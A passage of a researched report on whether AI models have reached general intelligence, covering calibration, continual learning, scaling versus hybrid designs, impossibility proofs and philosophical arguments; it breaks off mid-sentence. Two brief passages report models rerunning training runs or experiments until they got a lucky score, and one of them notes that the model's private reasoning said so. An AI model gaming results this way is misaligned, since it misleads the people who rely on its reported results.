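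The ratio is also sensitive to a few results. METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's curve as if it had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Its $t_{50}$ fell from 12 hours to 9 and its $t_{80}$ almost doubled, so the ratio more than doubled. The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range.

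Because of these problems, the long-task argument provides little evidence about metacognition. Researchers could test metacognition more directly by planting a mistake halfway through a job and checking whether the agent, or a person, finds it.

### Do models know what they don't know?

Researchers usually test self-monitoring by asking a model how confident it is in its answers. Calibration means that confidence matches accuracy, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Sensitivity means being more confident about right answers than wrong ones.

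A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and vice versa. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right. The first assigns 80% confidence to every answer, which makes it perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answers to check. The second assigns 60% to every right answer and 40% to every wrong one, so it is badly calibrated, but its lower confidence identifies every mistake. An agent needs the second model's ability to decide which step of its work to redo.

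Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2022 study which found that models' confidence scores on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, meaning they closely matched how often the models were right. It also found that models could be trained to predict whether they would know an answer before they saw the options. Training on human feedback later made GPT-4's calibration worse, possibly because the systems that score answers during this training give confident ones higher scores. Models mostly overstate their confidence when they put it into words. Some overconfidence therefore comes from how models are trained, and a model may have better information about its own reliability than it reports.

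*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that leading models still largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully. But telling a model in its instructions that it has good metacognition consistently helped, as did rewarding accurate self-assessment during reinforcement learning. The survey also covers work in which GPT-5 was about as good as people at reporting how it makes decisions, while GPT-4o was not.

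However, a model may estimate difficulty well without knowing its own abilities, just as a student can know that most people find a question hard without knowing whether they would get it right. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports that a model's estimate of how hard a question is predicts other models' success about as well as its own. Sending each question to the most confident model therefore works badly. The estimates may apply to other models partly because models tend to fail at the same tasks, so accurate self-knowledge in one would also predict another's mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Other researchers have trained models to predict their own behaviour better than outside observers could, so some self-knowledge seems possible.

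A model can also notice a problem without admitting it. When Claude Fable 5 repeated training runs to get a lucky score, it wrote in its private reasoning exactly what it was doing, so better self-monitoring wouldn't have fixed this.

### Why a model's weights stay fixed

An agent that notices a mistake today can still repeat it next week, because using a model doesn't change its weights. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), companies update deployed models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

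One reason is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights contribute to many abilities, so training a model only on new material can quickly damage what it knew before. Some methods try to make changes that leave old behaviour alone. If one layer of a network turns an input $h$ into $Wh$, then changing its weights by $\Delta W$ gives

$(W + \Delta W)h = Wh + \Delta W h$

Changing a layer's weights by $\Delta W$ doesn't affect its output for an input $h$ if $\Delta W h = 0$. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) uses this idea to steer updates away from the patterns of activity that earlier tasks produced, and reports a good balance between keeping old skills and learning new ones. But each skill the method protects leaves less room for later changes, which could be a problem for a system that learns for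 years.

Another reason is trust. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is losing its certification, rather than the computation required. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals apply only to the exact model file that was checked. The paper proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing that file. The certification would still match the file, but a system that behaves differently after learning may still need new tests.

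In November 2026, Jiajun Fan and colleagues showed that a model can choose changes to its own weights. *An AI Model Just Rewrote Its Own Weights* (Faisal, 2026) describes how a model with 27 billion weights studied its graded answers to mathematics problems. It found and weakened an internal pattern that distinguished finished answers from those that had run out of tokens. Its accuracy on 490 new problems rose by 6.6 points. Downes (*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, 2026) thinks people may later see the work as a turning point. It combines noticing a fault with a lasting repair, which critics say models can't do. But the model had graded answers to learn from and fixed one bad habit, which is a long way from learning a new job over several months without losing other skills.

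### Is this the main obstacle to doing whole jobs?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that models' inability to learn from experience is a barrier to AGI. He thinks big companies have been slow to adopt language models because it is hard to get ordinary humanlike work out of them, not because managers are old-fashioned. Interconnects quotes him as saying that he had spent over a hundred hours building small AI tools for his podcast, and that this made him expect AGI to arrive later. A new human assistant may be poor at first but improves with correction, whereas a model starts each session afresh, so the user has to explain the same preference again or write it into the instructions.

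In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel added that AI companies were paying for practice environments to teach models specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He thought this would be pointless if the companies were close to a system that learns on the job as people do. It might still be worthwhile, since a company can sell a model that uses Excel well today while it works on one that could learn Excel by itself.

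The main reply is that a system can learn without changing its weights. It can keep recent events in its context, write lessons in notes, and search old files when they become relevant. In ARC-AGI-3, systems scored far higher when they kept a fuller record of play. Notes also have advantages over weights, because a manager can read, correct and delete them.

Patel doubts that longer contexts will be enough. TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025) summarises his view that going from 2 million tokens to a billion would take too much computation. In the standard design, the model compares every token with every earlier one, so a context 500 times as long needs about 250,000 times as many comparisons. But a job may not need a billion tokens. Someone who listened to speech at 150 words a minute for eight hours would hear about 72,000 words a day, or roughly 20 million tokens in a working year. That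 leaves out everything they see, but an agent with good notes wouldn't have to reread all of it.

Experience on a project can make people much faster. Kwa and colleagues gave real problems in METR's own software to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Three models from 2024 performed like capable newcomers, doing about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

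The dispute is over how much of the maintainers' advantage an agent could get from notes. Kwa and colleagues say the advantage includes memories of past bugs, knowledge of the organisation's priorities and fluency with the code. An agent could read about the first two. Fluency is more like a skill that people get through practice, though an agent can partly make up for lacking it by searching all the code in seconds. If Patel is right, an agent that relies on notes should soon stop improving at a job while a person keeps getting better. METR's current tasks can't test this, because they need little background knowledge and none takes a person more than 30 hours.

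## Will more training close the remaining gaps, or is a different design needed?

A company that wants a model to retain what it learns after release could train it to keep better notes, or it could design a network whose weights keep changing. Many of the other weaknesses present a similar choice between more training and a different design. Some researchers expect bigger models and more reinforcement learning to close the remaining gaps. Others think neural networks need explicit symbols and rules, and a few argue that no method of learning from data could produce a human-like mind in any practical amount of time.

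If more training is enough, weaknesses should shrink from one model to the next without a change of design, even on tasks that no program can score. If the design is at fault, the same failures should return whenever a problem differs enough from the training data, however large the model is. If learning is impossible in practice, careful tests should keep showing that AI systems behave very differently from people.

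The line between more training and a new design is blurry. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the current approach as training large transformers on human-made text, fine-tuning them and then freezing their weights. It calls a change an "evolution" of this approach if a large community already works on it with leading models, and says AGI will need some evolutions. Building in an explicit world model, as LeCun wants, might be a shift rather than an evolution. But by this definition a radical idea stops being a shift once enough people work on it, so a prediction that AGI needs no shift would be hard to refute.

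### The case for scale

The best-known argument for scale is computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay on the "bitter lesson". Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, summarises it as arguing that computation has driven progress in AI more reliably than knowledge built in by hand. *Position* (2026), which argues for multi-agent systems, quotes DeepMind researchers who wrote in 2022 that scaling could produce an agent that can do many tasks and learn others with little extra data.

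*Position* objects that scaling brings diminishing returns. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, falls slowly with the computation $C$ used in training:

$L \propto C^{-0.05}$

Ten times as much computation therefore cuts the loss by only about 11%. But the loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Newer models can complete far longer tasks than GPT-4 could, and nobody could have predicted that from the slow fall in loss. Some of that progress came from reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't cover.

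### Why checkable work improves fastest

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell good attempts from bad ones. Suppose a model solves a hard mathematics problem only 2% of the time. If it makes 64 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 0.73$

so there is usually a good attempt to reinforce. As the model improves, harder problems come within reach, and nobody has to grade anything by hand.

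Now suppose the task is to write a useful report, and another model does the grading. In a made-up case, the grader approves 90% of good reports and 20% of bad ones. If only 2% of the reports are good, the share of approved reports that are good is

$\dfrac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.2} \approx 0.08$

Training would mostly reward bad reports. The grader's random mistakes would tend to average out, because it would still approve good reports more often, but its systematic mistakes would not. If the grader is too easily impressed by confident prose, the model will learn to write confidently. Mathematics largely avoids this problem because a proof checker such as Lean accepts almost no invalid proofs.

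A finished system can also use a checker to filter its attempts. These two advantages explain much of why AI could prove famous conjectures in 2026 while research agents still failed to abandon bad ideas. The uneven success rates of OpenAI's own agents showed that they don't explain everything.

### Does the training carry over?

If models learn only to satisfy checkers, their performance on tasks without a checker will fall further behind their performance on tasks with one. But some habits that help with mathematics, such as testing an intermediate result or going back after a mistake, should also help elsewhere.

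There is little evidence on whether more training will close the remaining gaps. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's staff tasks despite similar benchmark results, which suggests that benchmark skill carries over to other tasks more in some models than in others. Training models to score well may even teach them bad habits, such as rerunning an experiment until it gives a lucky result, as the models in Epoch's invention test did.

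Comparing finished products can't settle the question because they differ in too many ways. A better experiment would be to give one of two copies of the same model extra reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, then have experts grade reports by both without knowing which copy wrote which.

### Marcus's argument

Gary Marcus has argued for more than two decades that neural networks generalise poorly outside their training distribution, the range of cases that resemble what they trained on. One of his early examples is a small network that learns to copy binary numbers. All the numbers in training are even, so they all end in 0:

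| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 0010 | 0010 |
| Training | 1000 | 1000 |
| Training | 1010 | 1010 |
| Test: a person | 1111 | 1111 |
| Test: the network | 1111 | 1110 |

A person sees that the rule is to copy the input. The network gets the last digit wrong because of how it learns. Standard training changes the weight on a connection by

$\Delta w = -\eta\,\delta\,x$

where $x$ is the activity of the input unit, $\delta$ measures the error at the output and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The last input digit is always 0 in training, so $x = 0$ and its weights never change. The output unit for that digit simply learns to produce 0. Marcus concluded that a mind needs variables, so that it can represent a rule such as "the output is *x*, whatever *x* is".

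Modern networks avoid this mistake. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so what it learns about a 1 in one place can help in another. But researchers still make the general argument. Bakshi cites Marcus and Ernest Davis's 2019 argument that recognising statistical patterns isn't enough for robust generalisation, and *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) claims that AGI can't emerge from current neural networks "regardless of scale". The paper relies partly on Searle's Chinese room argument, which doesn't predict any failures in performance.

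Marcus's version does imply failures, and the evidence for them is mixed. Irrelevant sentences in school arithmetic problems caused models from 2024 to make mistakes but barely affected some released a year later. But leading models in 2026 were still much worse at using the rules of newly written grid puzzles than the rules of public ones. It is also hard to tell what falls outside the training distribution when companies don't publish their training data, so a critic can always suspect that a model succeeded because it had seen something similar.

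### Are systems that write code already hybrids?

The hybrid systems that Marcus wants are often called neuro-symbolic. In *Beyond big models*, Francesca Rossi of IBM gives Brodsky the example of a system in which a language model generates an answer and a symbolic component checks whether it makes logical sense.

By that description, hybrids already exist. A chatbot that writes and runs a Python program combines a neural network with an interpreter that follows explicit rules exactly. The computer scientist Marijn Heule described a fuller division of labour for mathematics to Quanta Magazine (2025). The language model splits a statement into smaller pieces, an automated reasoner proves each piece or finds a counterexample, and the proof checker Lean verifies that the pieces together imply the original statement.

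Marcus may mean that a complete system needs symbols somewhere. These systems support that claim, but developers have already added symbols to them, so the need for symbols isn't much of a barrier. He may instead mean that symbols must be part of the network's own design. The evidence for that is weaker, because GPT-6 Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games almost perfectly without a code interpreter. It kept notes in its own shorthand, which one could call symbols, but by that definition every reasoning model is a hybrid, and the claim no longer predicts that any of them will fail.

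Adding an interpreter also doesn't solve the whole problem. The network still has to turn a messy situation into a program.

### Starting from the symbolic side

Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, approached the question from the other direction by seeing how far they could get with no neural network at all. Their 2026 program AlexNot solves ARC puzzles by searching for a short program that explains the examples. In outline, it looks for the lowest value of

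$\text{cost} = \text{complexity of the program} + \text{errors it leaves}$

In the miniature puzzle from the start of this report, the rule is to mirror the grid. The short program "mirror left to right" leaves no errors, and neither does a program that lists every output cell, but the list is much longer and can't handle a new grid. AlexNot searches for programs by an evolutionary method, with built-in pattern-matchers based on ideas such as movement and counting to help choose which programs to try.

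AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035. ARC Prize lists the top three scores in its 2025 contest as 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at $0.20 a puzzle, so AlexNot scored in the same range for less than a five-thousandth of the cost. The comparison somewhat favours AlexNot, because the contest used private puzzles and anybody can study the public ones while writing a solver.

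When Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, the combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard. If the leaderboard puzzles are about as hard as the private ones, AlexNot added seven or eight points, so it must have solved some puzzles that NVARC couldn't. Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, got a similar gain by giving a language model a list of the objects in each grid and candidate transformations from a fixed set. The model's score on the public puzzles rose from 16% to 24.4%, and to 30.8% when they combined it with another solver.

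These results show that symbols can help and can be very cheap, but not that AI needs them. The winner of the 2026 contest did far better than either combination. People also supplied AlexNot's basic ideas. These suit puzzles built from the same ideas, but the ideas needed for a hospital ward would be much harder to write down. Case and Danger themselves don't want a return to purely symbolic AI.

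Bakshi thinks it is a mistake to frame the question as a choice between scale and a new design. He lists 23 requirements for general intelligence, drawn from fields that include law and economics, and argues that progress on one doesn't bring progress on the others. Even if he is right that no single advance can produce AGI, several advances together still might.

### A proof that learning can't work

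van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that neither scale nor a better design can help, because learning to behave like a person is computationally intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ bits drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. $B$ is the set of possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the ones a person might show in that situation. Dr Ingenia has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit, for which

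$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[A(s) \in B_s] \;\ge\; \dfrac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$

The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, so the program only has to beat guessing by a margin $\varepsilon(n)$. That margin can shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The method is also allowed to fail most of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low so that their result would apply to any serious attempt at human-like AI.

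Their theorem says that no method can meet even this standard in a time that grows as a fixed power of $n$. For a sense of scale, if the time doubled with every extra bit, a situation of 100 bits, enough to encode about a dozen letters, would take around 10³⁰ steps. The proof works by contradiction:

1. In a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver gets samples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either some short, efficient program always gives the right answer, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which.
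2. Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this problem is intractable.
3. Suppose that a fast method could solve Dr Ingenia's problem. Run it on the samples several times, and test the resulting programs on new samples.
4. If one of them beats guessing, a perfect program exists. If none does, there almost certainly isn't one. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts step 2.

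Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to step 3. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on data about people, but the proof applies it to the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which could follow almost any pattern. So the proof shows only that no method can learn from every kind of data, which computer scientists already knew.

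Guerzhoy points out that the proof, if sound, would also show that no machine could learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, because nothing in the proof depends on the data being about people. Neural networks have classified these photographs since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

Real data have structure that a learner can exploit. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and convolutional networks learn easily from photographs because their design suits images. Cryptographic functions produce data that nobody can learn to predict, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is like that data.

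One could try to repair the proof by saying that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one. Guerzhoy replies that people would often need pen and paper to do so. Learning may become much easier if the data include the written steps. If they are left out, the task is as unnatural as predicting coded messages without the key.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to refute the proof, though he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Language models also appear to meet the theorem's low standard for written text, since they predict the next word far better than random guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that writing is only part of what people do, but their proof doesn't identify which parts would be too hard to learn. Their claim that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable is better supported, and Guerzhoy agrees with it.

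*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a different formal argument, that a system can be general only relative to some range of tasks and some budget, and that scaling can't guarantee success everywhere. These limits also apply to people, so they don't prevent AI from matching human abilities.

### What researchers thought in 2025

Many AI researchers have doubted that scale is enough. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of its community. TechSpot reports that 76% of respondents thought adding more computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who contributed to the report, criticised the vast investments in scaling.

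AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, of whom about 20% were students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a company. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and about 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems. The 76% may therefore come from fewer than 475 people. Of those who answered on reasoning, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic. It isn't clear how they would count a language model that runs code.

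The survey's date matters more than any of this, because in early 2025 no model had come close to solving ARC-AGI-2, and the AI-found proofs of 2026 were more than a year away. According to The Decoder, the report's panel saw gaps in long-term planning, continual learning, human-like memory of events and causal reasoning, among others. The question was also about "current" approaches, so someone who answered "unlikely" could still be right if AGI arrives through methods that were not yet in use.

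No newer survey seems to have repeated the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a large survey of AI authors, whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. But those answers date from 2023, and the median was 13 years earlier than in a survey conducted the year before. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of leading systems. People can hold that view whether or not they think scaling will produce AGI.

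### How past claims turned out

Predictions from both sides have failed. In 1957, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that machines would handle the full range of human problems in a "visible future" (quoted by Van Rooij and colleagues). When ARC-AGI-2 came out, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that pure language models scored 0% and that scaling up alone would not close such gaps (quoted by Willison, 2025).

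| Date | Claim | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon: machines will soon match the range of the human mind | Researchers still disagree about whether any machine does, almost 70 years later |
| 2020 | Bender and Koller: a pure language model can't do sums such as three plus five | GPT-3 added two-digit numbers the same year |
| 2024 | van Rooij and colleagues: for decades, no AI will come close to even one general human capacity | Too early to tell, and people disagree about what counts as close |
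| March 2025 | Kamradt: scaling up alone won't close the gap on ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% within a year and a contest entry 91.25% within two, using more than scale |
| 2025 | Most of AISI's interviewees: AI doesn't produce original insights of scientific value | AI systems proved several famous conjectures |
| October 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues: models score zero for storing long-term memories | Notes help, but models still don't learn lastingly as people do |
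| November 2025 | *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*: current networks can't produce AGI at any scale | Undecided |
| March 2026 | The designers of ARC-AGI-3: even an AI that finishes the games will need far more actions than people | GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many |

These claims aren't a random sample, so the proportion that failed means little, but the kinds that failed are more informative. Claims that AI couldn't do a particular, well-defined thing were often proved wrong within a year or two. Claims about AGI as a whole are still undecided, partly because people can't agree on what would decide them. The same is true of optimistic forecasts. Fortune (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that AGI "could come as early as 2026", and people still disagree about whether it has.

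The barriers fell partly because models got larger, but also because companies trained them to reason in steps, gave them more computation for each problem, and built harnesses that kept better records. Yann LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that scaling up language models alone wouldn't lead to human-level AI, and nothing since has refuted that. But the advances in training, computation and harnesses kept the neural network at the centre, so they are also evidence against critics who thought it had to be replaced.

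Complaints about what current systems do can go out of date even faster. Rossi told Brodsky that models which solve Olympiad problems still fail at simple arithmetic, but by 2026 even a cheaper model such as Claude Haiku 4.5 made few mistakes on school problems. *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a blog post about theoretical computer science, reports that its author couldn't get an AI to write a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact in the field. OpenAI's Lean version of its Unique Games proof, in the same field, followed in October 2026.

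### Tests chosen because models fail them

A record like this is biased, because critics look for tests that models fail. ARC Prize does so openly. Such tests can be valuable, but their first scores exaggerate how weak models are in general, and some of the later improvement may not be real. Suppose a model solves each of 1,000 puzzles half the time, at random, and a critic publishes the 500 it happened to fail. The model scored 0% on those puzzles when the critic chose them, but would score about 50% on a second try without having improved.

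Developers bias the record in the other direction by training on existing tests or similar problems. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning models score so high that the test no longer separates them. Researchers have also found test questions in the training data for many widely used benchmarks. When a once-impossible test becomes easy, the models may have gained a general ability or had a lot of practice at that kind of question.

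Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that change every month, questions generated at the moment of testing, and tightly controlled private test sets. These measures make it harder to train models on the test questions, but critics can still choose tasks because models fail them. Researchers can avoid this by using tasks that somebody wanted done anyway. Epoch's tests of models on its own staff's work come closer to this than most benchmarks do.

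## Do the gaps show that general intelligence has not arrived?

Language models still do badly at some things most people can do, such as learning a job over several months. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), who work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science, argued in the Nature comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that the models have general intelligence anyway. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had made a similar case in 2023, in Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared language models to the ENIAC of 1945, which was already a general-purpose computer, though far slower and less reliable than today's.

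### The argument from behaviour

The Nature comment defines a general intelligence as a system that can do almost all the mental tasks a person can. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that the system doesn't have to be perfect, since no person is, or work as a human brain does. It also doesn't have to be able to do everything. People can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can, and this doesn't count against their intelligence. The comment sorts the evidence into levels, from ordinary conversation up to revolutionary discoveries. Few people ever reach the third level, and the comment concludes that models have passed the first two, conversation and expert work.

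The argument rests on how we judge other people. We infer that a colleague understands accounting from what she says and does, because understanding explains this better than anything else would. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, and *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) credits Gilbert Harman with popularising the idea in 1965. If the lawn is wet in the morning, we infer that it rained, unless we know that somebody ran a sprinkler. Chen, Belkin and colleagues think the behaviour of language models supports the same inference as the colleague's behaviour, and that refusing to draw it holds machines to a stricter standard than people.

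How strong the inference is depends on the rival explanations. If $C$ means that a system has some capacity and $E$ is the evidence, then

$\dfrac{P(C \mid E)}{P(\text{not } C \mid E)} = \dfrac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \dfrac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E \mid \text{not } C)}$

Suppose 80% of people who know the law pass a law exam, and 1% of those who don't know it also pass. A pass makes the odds that a person knows the law 80 times higher. A model trained on thousands of past exams might pass 80% of the time if it knew the law and 40% of the time if it didn't, so a pass only doubles the odds that it knows the law.

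The philosopher Tim Maudlin made this objection, without the numbers, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argued that considering whether an answer came from an unaided human brain isn't bias, because it is relevant evidence. He is right, so the same behaviour can justify different conclusions about a person and a machine. But the 40% would vary by problem. On a problem unlike anything in the machine's training data, it might be close to zero, and success would then count for about as much as it does in a person.

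### How good are the answers to the objections?

Critics who say that models only recombine patterns from their training data expect them to fail on truly new problems. The Nature comment cites new mathematical problems that models had solved, and the conjectures that AI systems proved in the autumn are much stronger evidence of the same kind. These proofs don't show that a model will correctly use every concept it can define, and the studies of potemkin understanding found that models often failed to do so.

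Chen, Belkin and colleagues respond to the objection that AI models lack world models by arguing that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. This defines a world model by ability, so it won't satisfy anyone who thinks a world model has to be a particular kind of internal representation. The standard can also be demanding, depending on which circumstances change. The transformer that Vafa's group trained on orbits made excellent predictions for new solar systems but poor ones about forces, so a few correct answers to "what if" questions are not enough to show that a model meets the standard.

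Models also need far more data than children do. The comment's answer is that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a year. This reasoning holds for chess, where the rules never change, but general intelligence requires handling tasks that nobody prepared for. If both masters had to learn a new game in a week, the slower learner would probably do worse.

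A better answer is that a system can be slow to train but quick to learn afterwards. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, won unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. But without saved notes it wouldn't remember those games the next day, and the chess example doesn't address that weakness.

### Is it only statistical approximation?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, that the comment mistakes an increasingly good statistical approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar settings. High benchmark scores don't establish such competence, partly because companies train models to do well on benchmarks.

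They also point out that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In 1964 Herrnstein and Loveland reported that pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could do the same with photographs they had never seen. Few of us would conclude that a pigeon has our concept of a person. The obvious way to find out is to test other uses of the concept, and a pigeon would presumably fail most of those tests. The example shows that one kind of behaviour is too little evidence of a concept, but it doesn't show that behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence.

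Their example from AI is less convincing. They say that models often reached the same verdicts about news sites as people did, but used different criteria. However, when people and a model followed the same steps, their verdicts also differed.

An approximation that was good everywhere would be as useful as the real thing, so the distinction matters in practice only if the approximation breaks down on unfamiliar problems. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that current systems are brittle, struggle with long chains of reasoning and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They dismissed AI solutions to some of Paul Erdős's open problems as rapid searches through existing techniques. They also noted that some of these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, which is not true of the Riemann hypothesis.

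### Does the known mechanism explain the behaviour?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, objects to treating people and language models alike as black boxes. He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of their behaviour. In his view, the statistical optimisation of token prediction already sufficiently explains what language models do, so we don't need to infer intelligence as well. To establish that a system is an AGI, somebody would have to show that the known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour.

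But a person can know how developers train a system without knowing what it computes. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a fuller statement of his view, Vannacci accepts that it is often hard to trace how a model reached a particular answer, but says this makes the model complex rather than mysterious. That isn't enough, because nobody could have worked out from the training objective alone which of the Othello models would form a coherent picture of the board. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature comment, told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

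Two explanations of the same behaviour can both be true. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner observe that a piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, yet it can produce harmony. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) applies the point to token prediction. If a text says that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, predicting the next word of the conclusion is also a simple logical inference. The paper adds that "it predicts tokens" explains any output equally well after the fact, so we can't use it to predict which problems a model will get right.

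Vannacci's standard would also seem to leave us no grounds for calling people intelligent if neuroscientists could one day explain everything we do by the firing of neurons. He could reply that the concept of intelligence comes from people, so we don't have to infer that they have it. But then it is hard to see how any machine with a known mechanism could count as intelligent, although he says AGI is possible in principle.

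Part of his argument still holds. Training on human writing makes some human-like output much less surprising. For example, a model could describe pain because it has read people's descriptions of pain, and Grzankowski and colleagues accept this as an alternative to the explanation that the model feels something. Training on human writing is a much weaker alternative explanation when the output is a proof that nobody had written before.

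In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to functionalism, which he describes as the view that a machine is intelligent if it consistently behaves as if it were. Engineers train language models to produce the signs we use to recognise thought, so he considers it circular to treat those signs as evidence of thought. This is a good reason to distrust fluent, agreeable conversation, but it has less force where success doesn't depend on impressing anyone. Salvaggio accepts that it is hard to distinguish a machine that behaves as if it can code from one that can, because code either runs or doesn't. The same is true of a proof in Lean, which the software either verifies or rejects.

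The philosopher Edward Feser doesn't think this is a question of the best explanation. In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), he compares computers to stage magicians, whose methods can only simulate magic, however good the show. If developers fix a mistake that revealed a model's lack of understanding, he regards the result as a more convincing illusion. Readers of his blog asked whether his argument ruled out any particular behaviour. If it doesn't, then, like Searle's, it has no bearing on what AI will be able to do.

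### Treating a difference as an absence

Critics who infer a missing capacity from a failure are using inference to the best explanation too. Grzankowski and colleagues set out the reasoning like this:

1. If a model has a capacity, it should succeed at every kind of task for which that capacity is enough.
2. The model fails at one of these tasks.
3. The capacity is therefore no longer the best explanation of the model's successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

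A failure is often a good reason to be less confident that a system has a capacity. But Keller and Eisenmann argue that many critics conclude the capacity is missing altogether because they treat it as all-or-nothing. If a system either reasons as well as people do or doesn't reason at all, any significant difference from people proves that it doesn't reason. Keller and Eisenmann think Shojaee's group made this mistake with the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles, and that Ullman made it with the transparent bag of popcorn. People differ in how well they can tell what others believe, so a system with a low score may still have some of that ability.

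People also fail at things they are able to do. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know it was Noah's ark. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "This boy is my son." The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the mother. Some models still gave this answer when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. Grzankowski and colleagues suggest that in both cases a familiar question prompts a learned answer too quickly. A failure is weak evidence that a system lacks a capacity if a system with that capacity would often fail too.

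Treating capacities as matters of degree allows claims that are hard to refute, such as that a model has "some" reasoning ability. Anyone who makes such a claim should say how much ability the model has, and on which tasks. This approach also needs a threshold. The Nature comment requires a system to do almost all of the mental tasks that people can, so a very weak capacity may still disqualify it. A model's inability to store new memories in its weights during use is closer to a real absence than a low reasoning score is.

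### When does a success show presence?

Higher benchmark scores are some evidence that a system meets the requirements of general intelligence, but they aren't enough to establish it, because the benchmarks don't cover all the requirements. Bakshi goes too far in arguing that this incomplete coverage means the scores aren't evidence. Passing half of a driving test is some evidence that a person can drive, though not enough to justify giving them a licence.

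Maudlin argues that good answers could never be enough on their own. A large enough look-up table could contain a sensible reply to every message, and nobody would call it intelligent. He is right that behaviour can't define intelligence, but the table is hopeless as an explanation of real models. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 20-word messages is

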